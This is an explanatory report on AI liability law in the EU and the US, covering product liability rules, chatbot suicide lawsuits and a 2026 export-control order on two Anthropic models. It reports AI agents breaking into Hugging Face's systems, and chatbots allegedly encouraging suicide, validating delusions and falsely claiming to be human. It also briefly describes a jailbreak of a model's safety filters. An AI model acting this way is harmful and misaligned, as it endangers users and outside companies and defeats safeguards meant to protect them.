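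Under the new rules, the app is clearly a product. Ana shows the judge her hospital blood test and a screenshot of the recommended dose, which make her claim plausible. The judge orders the company to hand over its tests of the March model and the log of her readings. If it refused, the court would presume a defect and the company would have to prove that the app was safe.

The company complies, but neither its files nor its engineers can explain why the model doubled the dose. So Ana argues that proof is excessively difficult. The complaints file shows that eleven other users reported sudden jumps in their dose after the March change. Her expert also runs 100 old readings similar to hers through the March model, and 30 of the recommended doses exceed the medical guideline. The judge finds a defect likely and presumes that there was one. The burden of proof then moves to the company, which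 has to show that the app was not defective. It suspects that Ana typed in the wrong number, but its own log shows that she entered the right one.

Bleeding is a typical result of too much blood thinner, so the court also presumes that the defect caused Ana's injury. The company could rebut this by showing that she had an ulcer that would have bled anyway, but her scans show none. The company can't blame the March change, because that was its own update. Croatia keeps the development risk defence, but it fails here because the company could have tried the same 100 readings before releasing the model. Ana wins her €8,000, plus whatever Croatian law allows for pain and suffering.

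The result depends heavily on what Ana could show before the burden of proof shifted. If her expert had found two excessive doses in 100 and nobody else had complained, the judge might well have decided that a defect was possible but not likely, and she would have lost.

### How industry and claimants see the presumptions

The European Justice Forum, a Brussels group that represents business interests, wants the Commission to issue guidance on the presumptions, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive* (2026). At a meeting the same year, business leaders and legal experts warned that differences between national laws would split the single market and increase the risk of litigation. Companies have reason to worry about the presumptions, because almost any case about AI is technically complex. A judge sympathetic to claimants could find proof excessively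 difficult every time and leave the company to prove that a system nobody fully understands was safe.

Claimants can reasonably reply that the company chose to sell a system it can't explain and is better able than a patient to test it. The drafters also tried to avoid fully reversing the burden of proof by requiring the claimant to show that a defect or causal link is likely. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes at home. She said that nobody calls the charger innovative and that "we hold the manufacturer liable for damages".

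Industry has a stronger argument about national differences. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that proposals in Finland and Sweden describe the difficulty a claimant must face in less demanding words than "excessive". The directive generally forbids countries to be stricter or more lenient than its text, so a court may have to decide whether those words are allowed. Guidance from the Commission would help and cost little, although it wouldn't bind the courts.

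### A start date that was one day out

As first published, the directive applied to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 law continued to apply to those placed on the market before that date. Neither law would have covered a product placed on the market on 9 December itself. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), published on 7 May, changed the wording to "after 8 December 2026". The European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*, gives the uncorrected date.

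The old law will matter for years because it still governs products that were on the market before the new law applied. If Ana's app had launched in November 2026, she would have had to use the old rules unless the March model was a substantial modification, because a substantially modified product counts as new from the day of the change. If a product's safety rules set no threshold for what is substantial, a change isn't substantial if the manufacturer foresaw it in its first risk assessment. This gives developers a reason to list, before launch, every update they can imagine.

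Directives don't apply directly to companies, so each country had to write this one into its own law, also by 9 December 2026. Many governments waited until close to the deadline.

| Latest known position | Countries |
|---|---|
| Law passed | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft published, but no bill in parliament by late November | Austria, Bulgaria |
| Draft law by late summer | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
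| First steps by late summer | Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known progress by late summer | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Hungary was first, in December 2025. Germany's parliament voted on 8 October 2026, and the law was published in the official gazette on 27 October. Reed Smith reported the late summer positions and expected the Netherlands and Slovakia to finish in the autumn, so some of the countries it covered may have passed their laws since. Austria's consultation ended only on 12 November, and Januschewsky found no government bill on parliament's website on 4 December.

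If a country is late putting the directive into national law, its judges keep applying the old law. They should interpret it in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows, but the directive can't impose duties on a private company by itself. A patient in Vienna with the same app and injury as Ana could therefore lose a case that Ana wins. The Vienna patient might be able to sue Austria for its delay, but that would require a second lawsuit.

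The Commission can take governments that miss the deadline to court, but the process is slow. It starts with a letter of formal notice, which gives a government two months to reply. The Commission sent such letters over several other directives in September, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026). Bulgaria's draft would apply to products launched from 9 December even if parliament passes it later. This would protect victims, but companies selling there can't be sure of their obligations until it passes. Januschewsky advises Austrian developers to act as if the new law already applied, because the directive leaves the government little choice about its content.

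### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and, under some conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. These rules could have helped people whom product liability leaves out, such as job applicants rejected by a biased screening tool, and would have applied to careless deployers as well as developers.

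The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Someone with a fault-based claim now depends on national law and has to prove both the fault and its effect without special help from the EU.

The argument reopened in 2026 after AI agents broke into outside companies' systems. In an October debate in the European Parliament, the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. According to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, has also said that the Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents. But the Act works through duties and fines, which don't compensate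 the people or businesses harmed.

One victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and whose systems OpenAI's agents entered that summer. The new product law would do little to help a business in that position, because companies can't claim under it and it doesn't cover professional data. A developer may also have a defence if it was still testing the model and had neither put it on the EU market nor used it commercially in the EU. Van Sparrentak wants a liability act that covers testing and development, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested something similar for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Reviving the 2022 proposal would only partly fill this gap, because a business would still have to show that the developer was at fault.

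### Losses the law leaves with the victim

The directive doesn't cover purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. If an agent buys the wrong shares and loses a customer's savings, he has no claim under the directive, because nothing has damaged his body, his property or his data. Discrimination and breaches of privacy aren't grounds for a claim by themselves either. The woman whose benefits a city's scoring system held back could claim for her time in hospital if she could prove a defect and a causal link, but not for the unfair treatment itself, which other laws may cover.

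Free open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a business. A student who posts a free open-source model online therefore owes nothing under the directive to a person it injures. If a company builds the student's model into a paid app, the company is liable for the model's defects. A large developer that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services is probably liable too, because software supplied free of charge in the course of business still counts as a product. Januschewsky tentatively takes the same view of a free tool on a company's website.

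Even a successful claim may not bring in much. The directive requires full compensation for material losses, but each country decides how to calculate it and whether it covers pain and suffering. European courts generally award much less than American juries, and punitive damages are rare. Ana's €8,000 might not cover a technical expert, and a claimant who loses usually has to pay the other side's costs as well. A group action can spread these costs, but Austria requires at least 50 consumers, so Ana and the eleven other users would be too few there. If all twelve won €8,000 each, the company would pay €96,000, which may be less than it saved by not testing the March model properly.

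Liability is weakest against a catastrophe. The 1985 law let countries cap what a company owes for injuries caused by identical products. The directive forbids such caps, but a company still can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer has €2 billion in assets and insurance, and its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing €50 billion of harm. The average harm is €50 million a year, but the developer can lose at most €2 billion, so its own average loss is €2 million a year. It has no financial reason to spend €10 million a year removing the risk, although everyone else would benefit. If the disaster happened, the developer could cover only 4% of the victims' losses.

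If an attacker uses a model to build a weapon, Article 13 doesn't let the developer pay less because the attacker was also to blame. But the victims must first show that the model was defective, and it is uncertain whether the public is entitled to expect a model to resist a determined criminal. A court would probably be more willing to find a defect if the developer had advertised its safeguards and a simple trick defeated them.

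Countries may set up compensation schemes for victims when the liable company is insolvent, but the directive doesn't require them to, and it doesn't require companies to carry insurance. It excludes nuclear accidents already covered by international conventions, which make the plant's operator liable and require it to have insurance or other funds ready. The EU could require the same of companies that develop frontier models. An insurer would have trouble setting a premium for a disaster that has never happened, but it would have a reason to inspect the developer's safety tests before any disaster occurred.

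## American courts apply injury law to chatbots

Injury law in the United States comes largely from earlier court decisions, so judges can extend it to new technology without legislation. A judge considers why the law uses a term such as "product" or "duty" and decides whether it covers the technology. An American judge can therefore decide in a single lawsuit that software is a product, whereas the EU needed a directive to settle the question. A trial judge's decision binds only the parties, though other judges may find it persuasive, but an appeals court's decision binds the courts below it.

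The best-known example is a Florida case about a boy's death, which settled in January 2026 before a jury heard any evidence. OpenAI now faces many similar suits, including nine from state governments.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app for chatting with AI characters, many of them fictional. Sewell Setzer III began using it in April 2023, when he was 14. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarized his mother Megan Garcia's account of what followed. Sewell became dependent on the app, spent more time alone and left his school basketball team. A therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder but did not know about the app and blamed social media. Sewell talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*. Some of the conversations were sexual, and he wrote in his journal that he had fallen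 in love with one of the characters. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with that character.

Garcia sued that October. Her main claims were strict liability for a defective product, negligence, and failure to warn. She also alleged deceptive trade practices, because many characters insisted they were real people and some presented themselves as therapists. She sued the company, its two founders, and Google, where the founders had earlier built a similar chatbot. According to her complaint, Google had refused to release that chatbot, citing its safety and fairness policies.

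The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. In May 2025 she let almost all of it go ahead.

### Product or service

Strict liability applies only to products, and the defendants said the app was a service. Florida follows a standard legal text that doesn't define "product" but gives examples such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Earlier courts had refused to treat the ideas in the video game *Mortal Kombat* or in *Dungeons & Dragons* as products. However, a Florida court had accepted that Lyft's app was a product after a Lyft driver hit someone, who blamed the app for distracting the driver. That claim was about how the app worked rather than any idea it expressed.

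Conway made the same distinction, treating Character.AI as a product where a claim arises from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Product claims cover the lack of age checks, the lack of any way to report a conversation, and the characters' human mannerisms, such as stammering or appearing to type.

The line between design and expression is easy to draw for age checks but hard to draw for the conversations themselves. A character's warmth and its insistence that it is real are design choices, but they reach the user only as words. If a company trains a model to keep people talking, and the model then begs a boy not to leave, a lawyer could describe the message as a design defect or as expression. Conway didn't have to choose, because Garcia had alleged enough defects that were clearly about design, like those involving age checks.

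Conway also kept Google in the case. The component parts doctrine usually protects suppliers, but Garcia alleged that Google contributed the underlying technology and provided computing services that the app could not have existed without. Conway contrasted these services, which Google had tailored to one customer, with Twitter's, which the Supreme Court had declined to treat as help for terrorists because anyone could use them. A cloud provider that works closely with a chatbot company therefore has some reason to worry about this ruling.

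### The speech defence

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech from the government, including from damages awarded by a court. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* recounts Character Technologies' argument that judges had consistently used the amendment to dismiss suits against media and technology companies, even suits over the suicides of minors. A chatbot has no rights, so the company relied on its users' right to receive its chatbots' messages.

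Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but said she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech at that stage. The company had compared its characters to those in video games without explaining why words that a language model strings together are speech. She drew on an opinion about social media by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who reasoned that an algorithm carries out the choice of a platform's owners when they write it to remove certain posts, but that there may be no human decision for the Constitution to protect if they leave the choice to a language model.

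Free speech advocates disliked this. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), calls the analysis "cursory", and the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued in *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) that it was mistaken. They have a point. If a state banned chatbots from criticising its governor, most people would see a free speech problem, whoever or whatever wrote the criticism.

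But a case like Garcia's could continue even if a court treated the chatbot's output as speech. The law already allows claims over some speech, such as fraud and defamation, and a missing age check isn't speech. A court could protect what chatbots discuss and still let a jury decide whether the company should have kept a 14-year-old off the app.

### What the ruling settled, and how the case ended

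When a defendant asks for dismissal, an American judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim. Conway therefore did not find that the app was defective or that it caused Sewell's death. She accepted, for example, Garcia's allegation that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the risks. At trial the company's lawyers could have questioned Garcia about it. Eric Goldman, a law professor, wrote in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one might offer plaintiffs "false hope". He also thought such lawsuits might extinguish the AI industry.

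In July 2025, Conway refused to let the defendants appeal the ruling immediately, according to Rinkerman's *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (2026). On 7 January 2026, the parties told her they had agreed to settle. She dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). CNN's Duffy reported that the defendants had also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were still largely secret in July 2026.

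So no appeals court ruled on whether a chatbot is a product or whether its output is speech, and the public learned little about what the companies knew. It is understandable for a bereaved family to settle, but the incentives behind these settlements can distort the law. Suppose a company faces 100 similar claims and expects that losing an appeal in the first case would cost it $3 million per claim. If it puts its chance of losing at 40%, the appeal has an expected cost of $120 million, so paying the first family $10 million to settle is much cheaper. The company can keep settling the strongest cases and let a weak one reach the appeals court first.

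### Raine and the suits against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and offered to help him write a note, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Their claims are wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence.

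Other families followed, and in February 2026 a judge joined Raine with eleven other cases. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) records that OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it. The order also paused all twelve cases until a trial judge took them over. Joining the cases avoids repeated arguments and possibly different rulings, but the Raines, the first family to sue OpenAI, now had to move at the group's pace. Five of the eight cases in the original request concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

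| Case | Court | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia and four related cases against Character.AI | Florida, New York, Colorado and Texas | Settlement, January 2026 |
| Raine and the cases joined with it | California state court | Judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, August 2026 |
| The Soelberg estate's case against OpenAI | Federal court, California | Judge refused to dismiss or pause it, April 2026 |
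| Joshi v. OpenAI | Federal court, Florida | Filed May 2026 |
| Nine states against OpenAI | A state court in each | Florida filed in June 2026, the others in October |

In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the ChatGPT product liability cases and warned the lawyers to work together "without undue disagreement or delay", according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). On 14 October, Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that represents many of the families, and its co-counsel filed four more suits, which the group expects to join the existing cases, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

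In the Soelberg case, two courts may decide whether the same ChatGPT conversations caused the same deaths, and they could disagree. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, after ChatGPT had allegedly validated his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate sued in state court, where its case is now one of the twelve. His estate sued in federal court about three weeks later, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. OpenAI asked the federal judge to wait for the state court, but he declined because the state case would not resolve every claim, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports.

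The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public its products were safe when they were not. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. A state that sues over misleading safety claims doesn't have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death, which is the part of the families' cases most likely to fail.

### Four things to prove

A claimant generally has to show that the company owed a duty, that it breached the duty or sold a defective product, that the breach or defect caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. Strict liability removes only the need to show a duty.

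In Garcia, Conway found that releasing the app could give the company a duty of care, because Florida imposes one on anyone whose activity creates a general, foreseeable risk that they can control. The plaintiff needed this rule because Florida law doesn't normally make anyone responsible for preventing another person's suicide unless they have custody of that person, as a hospital does, and she conceded that the company had no custody. It is getting harder for companies to argue that they couldn't foresee the risk. OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that about 1.2 million of its 800 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT each week.

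A defect is harder to show, though the Raines have a good argument. They say that OpenAI already had the technology to cut off a conversation, because it blocks users who ask for copyrighted material, and that it chose not to do the same for self-harm. This is stronger than a general complaint that the chatbot was dangerous, since the Raines identify a safer design that OpenAI could have used. But ending the conversation may not be the safest response to someone in distress, as OpenAI's experts would surely point out. In their request to join the cases, the families also blame ChatGPT's ability to remember intimate details, its imitation of empathy and its tendency to agree with users. All of these features fall on the product side of Conway's line.

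Causation is the hardest element to prove. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI's defence in Raine is that Adam had shown serious risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. His parents have to show that he would probably have lived if the chatbot had behaved differently. They can't test this the way an engineer can test a failed brake, because nobody can rerun his last months with a better chatbot. Some of the 1.2 million people in OpenAI's figure would also die whatever the chatbot replied.

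The families do have unusual evidence in the written record of the conversations. An expert could run Adam's messages through a safer version of the model and compare the replies. That would show what a careful product would have written, though not what he would have done after reading it. Both sides can also use the record. A hundred referrals to a helpline may mean that the safeguard worked, or that the system detected the danger a hundred times and continued the conversation, so a jury would need to read the messages between the referrals.

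Some of the newer cases have a shorter chain of causes. In October the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for her to taper off the medicine that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). If she followed the schedule and died of a seizure, a doctor can explain the link. The chain is much longer in Joshi v. OpenAI, which concerns a shooting at Florida State University that the gunman allegedly planned with ChatGPT's help. The family suing has to persuade a court to hold OpenAI liable despite the gunman's own decision to kill. European courts can presume causation in some circumstances, but these American claimants have to prove it.

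Damage is the easiest element to prove when someone has died. But Conway dismissed Garcia's claim for her own emotional distress, because the alleged conduct was directed at her son and she was not present. Users who say a chatbot made them delusional will have to separate that harm from any illness they already had.

### Hiring software and other old laws

Judges have used the same method outside injury law. The company iTutorGroup used an AI hiring system that screened out older applicants, and it settled the US government's discrimination case. In *America’s AI Rules Are Being Written in Courtrooms*, Jamison and Chelle (2026) conclude from this case that employers remain responsible for what their software does.

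*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, concerns whether the supplier is responsible too. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. Workday replied that it wasn't the employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected Mobley's argument that Workday was an employment agency, but noted that the discrimination statutes also cover an employer's "agents". Workday could be one if employers had given it the job of rejecting candidates. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Like Conway, she had not decided whether the software was at fault.

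Causation is easier to prove here because discrimination law lets claimants use statistics. If the software passes 30% of applicants under 40 and 15% of equally qualified older ones, that gap is evidence of unlawful discrimination even if nobody can explain a single rejection. The defendant then has to justify the practice. Workday's customers keep records of thousands of similar decisions, whereas every conversation with a chatbot is different.

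Claimants don't always win under existing law. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court rejected a defamation claim over false statements by ChatGPT, partly because of OpenAI's disclaimers, according to Jamison and Chelle. The EU's product liability rules give warnings much less weight.

### California's bar on blaming the AI

Since January 2026, a California statute, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the system didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault.

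The law rules out a bad argument, but it won't help the Raines much, because OpenAI argues that ChatGPT didn't cause Adam's death, and the law still allows that defence. It should matter more for AI agents, which take actions on their own. One of Iowa's claims concerns OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, some of which broke into Hugging Face's systems. In a similar case under California law, OpenAI couldn't defend itself by saying that nobody had told the agents to do it, although it could still say that nobody had expected them to.

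### Whether courts are a good place to make these rules

The case for leaving AI to the courts is that judges base their decisions on real injuries and tested facts, and can adjust the rules as the technology changes. American claimants can also demand a company's internal documents before trial, and the families' lawyers expect terabytes of them. That evidence would be useful to legislators drafting a chatbot law.

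So far the public hasn't seen much of it. Sewell died in February 2024, and the case over his death ended almost two years later without a finding on any disputed fact. A year after the Raines sued, lead lawyers were still being chosen for their case. By the time a jury decides whether a chatbot was defective, few people may still be using that version.

The lawsuits have probably done more through pressure than through rulings, though that pressure starts only after somebody has been hurt. Character.AI banned under-18s from open-ended chat while it was fighting these cases. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The timing doesn't prove that the suits caused the changes, since both companies were also getting bad publicity.

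The rules may also differ from state to state. The eight complaints filed in October share lawyers and long identical passages, but eight judges will rule on them separately, and a ninth will rule on Florida's case. Some disagreement among courts is useful while nobody knows the right answer, but a parent in Kansas may not benefit if only Iowa's court makes OpenAI change its product.

Congress could settle at least the product question. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over defects. John McGinnis, a law professor quoted by JURIST, opposes strict liability for AI because he thinks courts can't know enough to weigh its full consequences and might discourage systems that do more good than harm. He is right that courts see a skewed sample, since people whom a chatbot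 talks out of suicide don't sue. But the makers of medicines have the same problem, and the usual answer is to measure the benefits and present the evidence in court.

The bill would have spared Garcia one long argument by classifying such apps as products, but it wouldn't prove that an app caused a death. To help families prove causation, Congress might borrow from its own copyright proposals. The TRAIN Act, pending in the House since January 2026, would let copyright owners demand a developer's training records, and would create a presumption of copying if the developer refused (The Fashion Law's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). A similar rule for injuries could presume causation when a company withholds its safety tests or chat records. The rule wouldn't help a family if the company handed everything over, as OpenAI might well do if it believes the full record supports its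 defence.

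## The US export-control order on two Anthropic models

Government officials can extend existing law to AI by deciding that a law they already administer covers it. This is usually faster than amending the law or waiting for a court, because officials can enforce their interpretation the same day.

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign national use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June, and no court ruled on whether the department had the power to impose it.

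### Eighteen days

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. The company therefore gave it only to a few trusted partners, who use it to defend computer systems. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Anthropic released both on 9 June.

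The order came that Friday at 5:21 pm. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented an Anthropic customer in a lawsuit over the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, and Bloomberg published it four days later. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The order covered everyone who was neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, including people living in the US and Anthropic's foreign staff.

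Many American companies lost access too. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised firms to search their sales platforms and coding tools for hidden connections to the two models, because software that sends requests automatically could break the rules without the firm noticing.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. The list of organisations included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable until the department withdrew the controls entirely four days later.

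### How using a chatbot could count as an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian products that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the regulations. The regulations cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item.

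If a chip company in Texas shows controlled designs to an Indian engineer on a temporary visa, US law treats this as an export to India, even though the designs never crossed a border. Lawyers call this a *deemed export*. The rule applies only when there is a "release" of technology or source code, the human-readable form of a program.

BIS normally adds new controls by publishing a rule. It can also send one company an *"is informed" letter*, a private notice that the company now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies at once, without public comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026), these letters often come before a broader public rule, and BIS has often used them to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to specific Chinese customers. It had not previously used one to cover every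 foreigner in the world.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds Lutnick gave. One is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

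Neither ground fits the order well. The regulation concerns listed countries, but the order applied equally to a nurse in Norway and a Russian intelligence officer. The act requires consultation and public notice before the government identifies an emerging technology, and two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives asked Lutnick whether he had followed those steps. Their letter, published as Office of Representative Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), contained twelve questions, including what evidence he had and whether he would treat other developers the same way.

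### Weights, answers and access

If a Canadian programmer working in Seattle on a temporary visa asks Fable 5 to tidy up some code, the government has to identify what Anthropic released to her before it can call this an export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), written by a law professor before the letter became public, considers three possible answers: the model's weights, its dangerous outputs, or any use of the model.

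The weights are the easiest to fit into the law, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put some weights under export control, though the government never enforced it and the Trump administration announced its withdrawal that May. But the programmer never receives the weights, which stay on Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would mainly affect the company's foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that it might deny access to some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

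The government has a more promising argument if it focuses on the models' outputs. Export rules already cover some software for cyberattacks, so an answer explaining how to use that software might count as technology under the rules, and Anthropic plainly releases an answer when it sends one to a user. This argument could justify blocking such answers, but not the programmer's tidied code. It could justify cutting off all foreigners only if the filters were too weak to tell the two apart. Lutnick's letter also named the models, not their outputs, and did not identify a controlled item that the outputs would help anyone use.

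The order therefore depended on treating remote use as an export, which BIS had declined to do. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it told companies that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on its website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that BIS said in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. The programmer sees an answer but learns nothing about how the model works.

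The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign companies of doing this, so it can hardly claim that access reveals nothing about a model. The Harvard essay responds that the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, the essay argues, distillation shouldn't make a chatbot's answer one either.

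The comparison is weaker if distillation is much easier than reverse engineering. Even then, distillation takes far more questions than the programmer would ever ask. A company can look for accounts that send millions of questions, so distillation is a poor reason to cut off everyone else.

Congress also seemed to think that BIS lacked this power. On 12 January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let BIS control foreigners' remote access to controlled items. Its Senate sponsors had said a month earlier that the 2018 act "does not explicitly address remote access" (Office of Senator Dave McCormick (2025)). The vote doesn't prove that BIS lacked the power, since legislators sometimes pass a law only to remove doubt, but it makes the department's claim in June to have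 that power awkward.

The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee and had still not been enacted by August. It was aimed mainly at Chinese companies that rent American chips through the cloud, although IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* notes that it could also affect how BIS interprets its powers over AI models. Even if the bill became law, BIS would still have to establish that a model is a controlled item.

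Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order. It dropped the case once the models were available again, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The order lasted 18 days, less time than most courts would need to rule on it. The department's reading of the law therefore remains untested in court, and nothing prevents the department from using it again.

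### Two accounts of the flaw

Both sides agree that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around some of Fable 5's filters. Bypassing a model's safeguards is called *jailbreaking*. The two sides disagree about how dangerous this jailbreak was.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak gave users a working cyberweapon. He said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it reluctantly imposed export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that officials also said the company had failed to respond seriously.

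Anthropic called the finding narrow. It wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the day of the order, that the government had given it only verbal evidence and that the flaws Fable 5 had found were minor and already known. It later reported that the model had also written code showing how to exploit one flaw, but eight other models, including Anthropic's own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could do the same. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

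The comparison with other models is the most useful evidence, because anyone with access to those models and to Amazon's report could repeat it. The government has published nothing that contradicts it, so on the public evidence Anthropic seems to be right that this jailbreak gave attackers little they didn't already have.

The government may have been worried about more than this one jailbreak, though. Fable 5 has the abilities of Mythos 5 behind its filters. If researchers could get past one filter within days of the launch, someone might soon get past the rest, and the public would then have a tool that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. The company had said that someone would probably find a *universal jailbreak*, one that gets past all the filters, eventually. The fear was reasonable, but it applied just as much on 1 July, when Fable 5 came back with one improved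 filter.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". Both statements could be true, since very strong safeguards may still not be enough for a very dangerous model. But outsiders can't tell unless CAISI publishes at least a summary of its assessment.

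### What Anthropic promised

According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and to report malicious activity. In its own, more detailed version, Anthropic promised to let the government test its most capable models and their safeguards before release, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, to provide staff and computing power for joint research, and to work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

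Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon found. The filter also stops more harmless coding requests and passes them to an older model. If the technique gave attackers nothing new, ordinary users lost some convenience for very little extra safety.

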